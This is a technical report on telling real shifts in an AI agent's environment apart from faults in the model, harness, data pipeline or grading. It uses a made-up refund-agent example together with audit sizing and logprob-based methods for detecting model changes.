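# Distinguishing Genuine Environmental Change from Model Error in Deployed AI Agents

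## Environmental change, model error and why the cause matters

An AI agent that has worked well for months can start to make more mistakes. The world around it may have changed, perhaps because customers ask for different things, a company rewrites a rule, or a supplier redesigns a website. The fault may instead lie in the model, the software that runs it, the data on its way to the model, or the way its operators count mistakes. All of these can produce the same rise in recorded mistakes. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and software engineers have each studied parts of the problem of identifying the cause, mostly for systems simpler than today's agents.

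Monitoring of deployed AI systems is still immature. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had trouble detecting drift and settling on a baseline for normal performance, and that they often lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

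### The agent and what surrounds it

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. A harness lets it act, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes the combination as agent = model + harness. The harness is all the code and configuration that is not the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the descriptions of the tools the model may call, the handling of memory, and the loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model before its next step. The serving system is the underlying hardware and software that run the model and return its output. The environment is everything outside the agent that it observes or acts on, including users, records, websites and written policies.

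The harness is worth naming separately because people tend to forget it. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, note that users of coding agents regularly report worse results after a harness update and blame the model. The researchers kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). So an agent's behavior and cost can change considerably even if its operator never changes the model.

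A monitor is any program or routine that keeps measuring a running agent and raises an alarm when a figure leaves its normal range. The figure may be the error rate or something less direct, such as how often the agent hands a case to a human. The normal range comes from a reference period, a past stretch of operation that the operators know was sound. *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests collecting two to four weeks of data to set this range.

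Most operators also store a trace of each run, which records what the agent received, what it did and what came back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent may end its run with a message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The rest of this report uses one invented example, a shop whose agent handles refund requests. For each request, the agent reads the order record, which is structured data (fixed fields such as price and delivery date), and the customer's message, which is unstructured (free text, perhaps with a photo). It then calls tools to look up the refund policy, pay the refund or pass the case to staff. The shop grades a sample of finished cases and counts an error if the agent paid a refund against the policy, refused one that the customer was owed, or paid the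 wrong amount. The error rate was 4% in the reference period and is now 9%.

On a hundred graded cases, that would mean an increase from four errors to nine, which chance alone could easily produce. Even if the shop has graded enough cases to rule out chance, it doesn't know why the error rate rose.

### How the world can change

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. For the refund agent, x is the order record together with the message, and y is the correct decision. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each pairing of input and right answer, and it always splits into two factors:

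p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The frequency of an input-answer pair equals the frequency of the input times how often that answer is right for that input. The split is useful because either factor can change while the other stays the same.

Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) In *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. The kind of picture has changed, but a cartoon cat is still a cat.

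Under **concept drift**, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from radiology, where certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that were once labeled bacterial pneumonia might be labeled COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

**Label shift** uses the other way of splitting the same distribution, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y). How often each label occurs, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. The model has not changed, so the X-rays coming in must be different. More patients now have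 pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

These categories overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that if cough were the only input, an epidemic would make a coughing patient much more likely to have pneumonia. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% chance of having it. When 5% have it, the chance is about 32%. This is label shift because the rate of coughing in each group is unchanged, but p(y | x), the probability of pneumonia given a cough, has risen more than thirtyfold. Someone who looks only at that probability could correctly call it concept drift.

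A monitor that tracks only inputs will miss any concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, however many mistakes the model then makes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case where every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight but the pictures stay the same, so no test on the pictures could detect the change.

### Four places an alarm can come from

So far x and y have been facts about the world. Operators have only records of them. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, therefore separate the actual values, x and y, from the recorded ones, x\* and y\*. Add the letter f for the whole agent, and the error rate on the shop's dashboard becomes:

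measured error rate = average of loss(y\*, f(x\*))

where the loss is 1 if the agent's decision differs from the recorded right answer and 0 if it matches. The figure can move because the environment changed (x and y themselves), because the data path changed (the route from x to x\*), because the model side changed (f), or because the measurement changed (y\*, or the rule for comparing it with the decision).

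A fault in the data pipeline is easy to mistake for a change in the environment. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that wants to predict which subscribers will cancel, partly from how active they have been. If subscribers use the service less, recorded activity falls and more of them will cancel. Recorded activity also falls if the database join that matches users to their activity fails and the pipeline fills the gaps with zeros, but then nobody has become more likely to cancel. This fault resembles concept drift, because a zero used to be a sign that a customer was leaving, and many of the new zeros belong to people who are as active as ever.

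On the model side, f changes when someone alters the weights, the serving system or the harness. The person who depends on the agent may not have made the change or even know about it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues show a session in which the harness updated itself without any user action, and Anthropic has published reports on its own incidents in which quality fell for model-side reasons.

People suspect measurement error less often than they should. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the team switched to a less restrictive harness. The fixes therefore don't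 account for the whole increase, but the first score was clearly a poor measure of the model's ability.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when nobody has made a mistake. AWS warns that if operators never update the baseline they set at deployment, the monitor will eventually flag every day as abnormal because normal use has changed.

### Why "environment or model" is not a clean choice

When a deployed model makes errors, the world and the model are often both to blame. In another case from Dive into Deep Learning, a shop's recommendation model works all winter but keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. The unchanged model is now wrong because the season is over. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) defines "model drift" as a change in a fixed model's expected loss when the data distribution changes, so a model can drift even if its weights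 stay the same.

The reverse also happens when a new kind of input exposes an existing error. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups, because its training set had none. Suppose it misses 1% of ordinary pictures and 50% of close-ups. When close-ups make up 2% of the pictures, the overall error rate is about 2%. If their share grows to 10%, the error rate rises to about 6%, although the detector does exactly as well on each kind of picture as before. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits any change in average loss into a part due to the new mix of inputs and a part due to a new relation between inputs and answers. The face detector's entire rise in error comes from the new mix of inputs, so the environment caused it, but the detector's weakness on close-ups should still be fixed.

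Agents make environmental change and model error even harder to tell apart because they act on the world they observe. A lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. The lender's own model has caused a real change in the environment.

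It helps to ask separately what changed and what needs fixing, because the answers can differ. When customers start sending a new kind of request, the environment has changed, but the fix has to be made on the agent's side.

### Matching the repair to the cause

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shift alarm shows that something changed but not why, though the possible causes need different responses. Different teams also have to fix them. Data engineers own the pipeline, machine-learning engineers run the model, and business teams set the rules that turn a prediction into a decision. A wrong guess about the cause sends the problem to a team that cannot solve it.

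| Source of the alarm | What it might be at the shop | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Customers start returning a new kind of product | Retrain or update the agent |
| Data path | A renamed field leaves the delivery date blank | Repair the feed, then recheck the cases it affected |
| Model side | A new model version or an edited system prompt goes live | Roll back to the last sound version |
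| Measurement | Graders begin to apply a stricter marking rule | Recalibrate, then grade old and new cases by one rule |

A business that rents its model from another company can't change the weights, so "retrain or update" will usually mean giving the model new instructions, reference documents or tools.

Where a team does train its own model, that one table entry covers several different tasks. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model, trained on census data from West Virginia, that predicts whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland merely has more of the people whom the model already misjudged, the team can reweight the data it has. If Maryland has groups that hardly appear in the West Virginia data, the team needs to survey them. If people with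 the same demographics find work at a different rate in Maryland, the old answers no longer hold, and the team needs new ones or better input variables.

Retraining does the most lasting damage when the cause is a data fault. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which sound stops working in a new release of the Facebook app. The model that ranks the news feed then receives false audio signals, for instance about whether the user has muted the sound, and its rankings get worse. If the company retrains on that day's data, the new model fits the faulty data, so performance suffers again when engineers fix the sound.

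Retraining can also be wasteful, because some shifts are harmless. Panda and colleagues give the example of new data that lies far from the model's decision boundary, on the correct side. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), two over-sensitive detectors signalled drift constantly on a Google dataset. Retraining at each signal used more energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, and with one of the detectors it sometimes lowered ROC AUC, a standard accuracy score, by 1%. On each of the three datasets, some other detector saved energy and kept the accuracy, so the problem was the choice of detector more than retraining itself.

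Software engineers naturally respond to failures by rolling back, which works when a recent release did the harm. It doesn't help when the environment has changed, because the previous version dates from an even earlier environment and will usually fail on the same new cases. The operator also loses whatever the newer version did better. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining, alerting and rolling back as separate responses. Its framework rolls back when a retrained model fails a trial on live data, when that model does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or when the data are corrupt. The framework imposes a waiting period after each rollback, since a system could otherwise oscillate between retraining and rolling back under the same conditions. The wait can be overridden if poor model quality caused the rollback, so that the system can still respond to a genuine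 change soon afterwards, but not if corrupt data caused it.

Engineers who mistake a real change for a broken feed might raise the low activity figures to their usual level and so erase the evidence that customers are leaving. Leest and colleagues measured mistakes of this kind, in both directions, on the streaming data. They compared two ways of estimating a model's current performance before new answers arrive. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, which amounts to assuming that the population changed. Optimal transport matches current records to old ones and keeps the old answers, which amounts to assuming that only the recording changed. They then simulated each cause and checked how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

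When behaviour had really changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01, optimal transport by 0.41, and assuming no change by 0.12. When a join had failed for half the records, importance weighting was off by 0.16, optimal transport by 0.05, and assuming no change by 0.09. So each method beat assuming no change only when its own assumption about the cause was right. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming no change. These results come from one dataset with simulated faults, and the sizes of the errors will differ elsewhere, but the pattern follows from what each method assumes.

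Recalibrating the measurement is the easiest repair and perhaps the most tempting. If the refund agent really has got worse, a more lenient marking rule will bring the dashboard back to 4% while customers go on getting wrong refunds. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of changing the agent when the measurement is wrong. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. The measured error rate will rise if either the agent or the graders keep using the old policy while the other applies the new one. If the agent has the old policy, it needs the new text. If the graders have the old policy, "correcting" the agent would make it pay refunds that the shop no longer owes.

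## Comparing old and new systems on old and new cases

The refund agent's error rate depends on the system that made the decisions, the cases it decided and the grader who marked them. Write E for the error rate. The shop has measured two values:

E(old system, old cases, old grader) = 4%

E(current system, new cases, current grader) = 9%

All three terms differ between the two lines, so a single before-and-after difference has many possible explanations. These numbers could come from a worse agent facing the same requests or a better agent facing much harder ones.

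Even a comparison that changes only the system can mislead if its cases or its grader are badly chosen. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 500 questions about whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply from the same year, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither usually checked by dividing. A test made only of composite numbers would have shown a large improvement. The reported decline in coding was also unreliable, because the grader failed any answer with extra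 text around the code and never checked whether the code was correct. The model's behavior had changed, but these tests could not show that it had lost any ability.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

The shop receives new requests every day without extra work, but staff have to spend time working out the right answers. The shop cannot identify concept drift from the requests alone, as a small example shows.

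Suppose 5% of requests concern purchases made 31 to 60 days ago. The agent pays all of these, because the policy text it looks up allows 60 days. It also makes mistakes on some more recent purchases, and these mistakes amount to 4% of all requests. Now imagine two worlds:

- In world A, the return period really is 60 days. The error rate is 4%.
- In world B, the management has cut the period to 30 days and nobody has updated the text that the agent looks up. Every payment on a late purchase is now an error, so the error rate is 4% + 5% = 9%.

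The same customers send the same messages about the same orders in both worlds, so p(x) is identical. The agent also makes the same decisions. Anything a monitor computes from the requests, the decisions or the agent's confidence therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. If the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of weeks in world B, it also raises one in 80% of weeks in world A, where nothing is wrong. A million more requests would improve the estimate of p(x) but wouldn't help distinguish the two worlds.

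Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an analyst has perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and answers and the new distribution of inputs. The analyst can work out the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge, plus any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible p(y | x) for the new distribution. Covariate shift is one such assumption, since it means that p(y | x) has not changed, and label shift is another. But in the paper's example, the two assumptions lead to different error rates from the same data for every classifier, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which assumption is true.

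In two experiments, monitors that don't use labels (the right answers) missed changes that affected only the labels, although these misses follow from how the experiments were set up. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) ran four such monitors on 1.37 million loans, and changing only the labels had exactly zero effect on their readings. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) tested a monitor that pools a model's estimates of its own error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.5 when only their labels changed.

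Real changes usually affect the inputs too. Customers who hear of a shorter return period may write different messages, and a monitor of inputs could pick that up, but it couldn't establish how many decisions had become wrong. For that the shop needs right answers for some new cases, which can take a long time to arrive on their own. Solozobov puts the delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days. Instead of waiting, the shop can have someone work out the right answers for a sample of new cases, which is called a labeled audit. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that such an audit supplies the information that unlabeled inputs lack.

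### The two-by-two comparison

An audit of new cases confirms the 9%, but it doesn't show whether the system or the cases account for it. To find out, the shop needs to compare both systems on both sets of cases. It already has the archived system's results on old cases and the current system's results on new ones, so it still needs to run the archived system on the new cases and the current system on the old ones.

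The shop draws a random sample of cases from each period and runs the archived and the current system on all of them, with payments switched off. One grader marks all the decisions without knowing which system made them. The grader applies the refund policy in force on the date of each case. During the run, the policy lookup must return the text it returned on that date. Otherwise the current system would apply a 30-day limit to a request from the 60-day period and look worse than it is. If the policy is in the system prompt, the shop has to replace it with the text from that date. The tests with fixed inputs in the next section take less work, so it makes sense to try them first.

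Suppose the error rates come out like this:

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Archived system | 4% | 9% |
| Current system | 4% | 9% |

The old and new systems get the same result on each set of cases, but switching from the old cases to the new ones adds five points for both systems. So the cases changed, and rolling back the system would not help.

"The cases changed" still covers several causes. World B produces this table because both systems read the same outdated policy. A new kind of product that both systems handle badly would also produce it, as would a data fault, such as a delivery date lost before it reaches either system. The shop can check for a data fault by sending the raw order records through the old data pipeline. If the error rate on new cases falls back to 4%, the new pipeline was at fault. Otherwise, a method from Cai and colleagues, covered in a later section,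 can separate the part of the rise due to a new mix of inputs from the part due to changes in the right answers.

Now suppose the results are different:

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Archived system | 4% | 5% |
| Current system | 8% | 9% |

Here the current system's error rate is four points higher than the old system's on both old and new cases. The new cases are one point harder for either system. The system is the main cause of the increase, and a rollback should bring the error rate down to about 5%.

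In both tables the two effects simply add up. They don't always. Say the shop has started to sell bundles of products, whose order records are very long, and a harness update now cuts off any record above a certain length:

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Archived system | 4% | 4% |
| Current system | 4% | 9% |

Errors rise only when the updated system reads the bundles, which statisticians call an interaction. The update doesn't raise errors on old cases because none of their records is long enough to be affected, and the bundles don't raise errors in the archived system because it reads the whole record. The size of the interaction is the update's effect on new cases minus its effect on old cases, here (9 − 4) − (4 − 4) = 5 points. It is zero in the other two tables.

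When the system change and the case change interact, there's no single correct way to divide the five points between them. If the shop imagines the system changing first, the system adds nothing and the cases add all five. If it imagines the cases changing first, the result is reversed. Either way, removing the cut-off fixes the problem.

Anthropic shipped a similar bug in March 2026. According to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change to its coding agent was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn. Sessions without a long break were unaffected, so a test set without such breaks could not have revealed the bug.

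Equal error rates can also hide a change, because two systems that each err on 4% of old cases might err on completely different ones. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a lasting set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones, and counting how often two consecutive versions choose a different outcome for the same request. These differences show the shop which cases to read, though they are not necessarily faults. The count misses changes within an outcome, such as when both versions pay a refund but in different amounts.

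### Keeping the grader fixed

Staff who marked the old cases months ago may have become stricter since then, so one grader should mark all four sets of decisions, including those already marked.

Many operators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Replacing the judge with a newer version can raise or lower the scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of specially selected proposals, but the difference was not clear on the wider pool. The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. An operator could correct for Qwen's leniency, but no adjustment can recover a ranking from identical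 scores. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of items are enough to identify which problem a new judge has.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses a similar set to monitor a judge continuously. People mark "anchor" cases once, and the current judge keeps re-marking them. The anchor cases never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks must come from the judge. In 60 of 60 runs with a real change of judge version, the method attributed the change to the judge. When a stricter scoring prompt also disturbed the main monitor, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs.

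However, an unchanged judge is not necessarily reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge can become less aligned with its operator's intentions when policies or cases change. A judge that has never processed a bundle may mark bundle refunds badly while still marking the old anchors perfectly. So people also need to mark some of the new cases.

### When the old system or the old environment is gone

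A business that rents its model may find that the archived version no longer exists. Every request to a retired model fails from the shutdown date on (Kim, 2026, *When the Model Retires*). Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. From code changes on GitHub, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown, too late to run the two versions side by side. Researchers also lose access to models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (a 2026 self-audit) found that ten of its fifteen models were gone about ten weeks after it tested them.

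The shop loses the archived system's result on new cases. Suppose it knows that both systems err on 4% of old cases and that the current one errs on 9% of new cases. If the archived system would also have erred on 9% of the new cases, the change in cases explains the increase. If it would have erred on only 4%, there is an interaction between the system and the cases, and the harness or the model needs attention. The shop can no longer find out which is true. It can reduce this risk by running the outgoing model on a random sample of current cases during the notice period. An operator that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy, along with the software that runs it.

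While both versions are still available, the shop can also compare them by randomly assigning each live request to one of them. In November 2026, InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* reported on a commercial tool that compares agent versions on production traffic. Random assignment fills in the column for new cases without reconstructing the environment, but it can't fill in the column for old ones.

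Old cases pose a different problem because a recorded environment can only return what it returned the first time. If the current system asks for a warranty record that the archived system never requested, the trace has no response to return. *AgentReplay* (2026) avoids this by repeating the recorded steps instead of letting the agent choose again. That works for measuring the speed of serving systems, which is its purpose, but a diagnosis depends on the agent's new choices.

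The comparison should include the cases where the agent departs from the record, since those are where the two systems behave differently. Because the outcomes of these cases are unknown, it is better to calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. Suppose the current system departs from the record on 24 of 400 old cases and errs on 16 of the other 376. Its error rate on old cases is then between 4% (16/400) and 10% (40/400), a range too wide to show whether the system got worse. A dated copy of the order database would narrow the range by providing results for new lookups, but it can't supply a customer's reply to a question that nobody asked.

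Results also vary by chance. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the agent. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. A later section discusses the questions raised by re-running a single failed case.

### What to store beforehand

Nobody can reconstruct most of this after an alarm. The shop should keep the following from the first day:

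- Version identifiers for the model, the harness, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the default settings. People often neglect this. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, found that only 14% of mentions of closed models in language-technology papers give an exact version. The date of each run matters too. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from the same named model passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chance could explain a single failure, but so could an unannounced change.
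- Full traces of every run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also stores the starting state, the configuration and the way each step depends on earlier ones, so that it can restart a run.
- Raw inputs, as they were before the data pipeline processed them. For the shop, these are the original order record and the customer's message and photo.
- Tool responses, including the policy text that the agent received that day.
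- A dated log of every change, including changes to policies, data feeds and marking rules. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across different systems, so somebody has to bring them together.
- Randomly audited cases with their marks. Complaints are no substitute, because Rao and colleagues heard that requests for feedback mostly draw answers from unhappy people. A customer who receives a refund against the policy has no reason to complain.

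The log of changes matters most when several changes overlap. Besides the bug with deleted reasoning, Anthropic lowered its coding agent's default reasoning effort on March 4 and added an instruction to write less on April 16. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that the company's own tests did not at first reproduce. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction.

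### How many cases to audit

An audit has to be large enough to tell a real rise from chance. Let n be the number of randomly chosen cases in each period, and let the true error rates be p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.09. The difference between the two measured rates has variance

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n = (0.0384 + 0.0819) / n = 0.1203 / n

The standard error is the square root of this. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So the true difference of 0.05 must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

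n = 2.80² × 0.1203 / 0.05² ≈ 377

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 381, so about 380 cases per period is a reasonable target. The shop would expect about 15 errors among the old cases and 34 among the new ones.

Detecting smaller differences takes far larger audits. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 cases per period, so an audit of 380 would probably miss the one-point effect of the new cases in the second example. If all four results in the bundle example came from separate samples, the shop would need about 620 cases in each sample, or about 1,240 per period, to detect the interaction.

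Running both systems on the same cases can save a lot of marking. If the shop drew a separate sample for each system, it would need about 550 cases per sample to tell the archived system's 4% error rate on old cases from the current system's 8%. If it ran both systems on the same cases, and the current one repeated all of the archived one's mistakes and added new ones, about 190 cases would be enough. The saving disappears if the two systems' mistakes are unrelated.

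The calculation also assumes that the shop tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating the test after every new case makes it more likely that a result will cross the threshold by chance. Li found that a common rolling test, repeated in this way, raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Operators who want to check continuously need a test that limits the total risk of a false alarm however often they look, such as the one Li uses.

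An overall audit can miss a problem that affects only one kind of case. When Li simulated a mild decline in only one topic, a single test across all topics never detected it, but separate tests for each topic detected it with the same budget. If the shop suspects one product line, it needs about 380 cases per period from that line alone to detect the same rise from 4% to 9%.

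## Checking whether the model or its software has changed

Running both systems on both sets of cases takes a lot of work, so the shop can first resend its agent some fixed test inputs. These inputs hold the environment constant because the request, the order record and the policy text are exactly the same as last month. If the replies now differ by more than chance would explain, the model or its software has changed. The shop doesn't need to work out the right answers, and the cheapest version of this test costs less than a dollar a year.

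What the test covers depends on where the inputs enter the system. A bare prompt sent directly to the provider's API (the interface through which other software calls the model) tests the weights and the serving system. A stored refund case run through the whole agent, with stored tool responses instead of live ones, tests the harness too. If only the whole agent behaves differently, the harness is probably the cause, although a serving fault that affects only long prompts would produce the same result.

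### How much an unchanged model varies

A language model rarely gives the same reply twice. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The serving system turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and lowering it makes the model pick the highest-scoring tokens more often. At T = 0 the model should always pick the top token, yet replies still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic, so the same prompt can get a different reply because the server is busier. The company Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as the main reason for the variation, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison.

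The shop therefore has to know how often its agent's decisions differ between runs on the same cases. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference beyond noise. Suppose the shop runs 200 stored cases twice on one day and gets a different decision on 6 of them. If next month's run differs from the first on 7 cases, that is no sign of a change, but 25 would be. This noise can be considerable. Kaplan notes that in a comparison of ChatGPT versions, repeat runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

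### Watching the probabilities of one token

Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) typically changes all of a model's weights, so it should affect the reply to almost any prompt, even a very short one. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. Some APIs also return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These are much more informative than the token alone, because a token's probability can fall from 41% to 39% without changing the text.

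The method, logprob tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the prompt N times in the reference period and N times now. The experiments used N = 10.
2. Average each token's logprob within each group. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Take the average absolute difference over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(then) − āᵢ(now)|.
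4. Run a permutation test. Pool all 2N replies, deal them at random into two groups of N, and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random deals that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the reference period and have averages of −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 now. Then S = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.2. If only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.004, and the shop has good evidence that the served model has changed. The permutation test doesn't require a theory of how logprobs fluctuate, because the shuffled replies show how large S gets by chance.

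To find out how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered variants of a model. It fine-tunes some of them on between 1 and 512 conversations, deletes a fraction of the weights in others, and adds random noise to the rest. Applied to five open models, it produced 290 variants. The researchers compared logprob tracking with a short algebra exam and with model equality testing, which compares whole responses:

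| Method | What it compares | AUC | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra exam | Right answers to 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself, so guessing would score 0.5. Costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so logprob tracking has a much clearer advantage in price than in accuracy. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

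Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 live endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, so they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even so, they found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because anyone can download the weights.

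Nobody outside the providers knows what these changes were. When the researchers asked about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned logprobs. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens. For example, a provider that shortened its answers at busy times might leave the first token unchanged.

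### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

If an API returns only text, the shop can still look for prompts whose replies would change at the slightest disturbance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs. For each one, two or more tokens tie for the top score, or come so close that noise determines which one is chosen. The paper's method, B3IT, sends these prompts at the lowest available temperature.

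With just two tokens in contention, the formula above gives the first one a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

If the scores are equal, p is 50% at any temperature above zero. If an update then raises z₁ by 0.01, p rises to 50.25% at T = 1, and the shop would need more than 600,000 replies from each period to detect the difference reliably. At T = 0.001, the same update raises p to 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough to notice. But if the first token was already 2 points ahead, it wins essentially every draw at T = 0.001 both before and after the update, so the replies won't reveal the change.

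The paper derives a signal-to-noise ratio that covers both situations. For two tokens, its square is p(1 − p)(d / T)², where d is the change in the gap between their scores. As the temperature T falls, the ratio grows without limit at a tie, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. When one token clearly leads, the ratio goes to zero, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows.

Border inputs turn out to be common, even though exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen. Computers round the scores, and noise in the serving system can tip a near-tie either way. B3IT finds border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping any that get different replies. When two tokens are evenly tied, all three replies match a quarter of the time, so the search misses some border inputs, although sending more prompts costs little.

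The same arithmetic explains why the method uses five border inputs at once. It collects 50 reference replies for each input, then three new ones at every check. If the model hasn't changed and an input is evenly tied, the three new replies will be identical a quarter of the time, so one such result means little. The chance of it happening on all five inputs is about 0.1%. On TinyChange variants of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best other method that relies only on text output reached 0.88 for $67.

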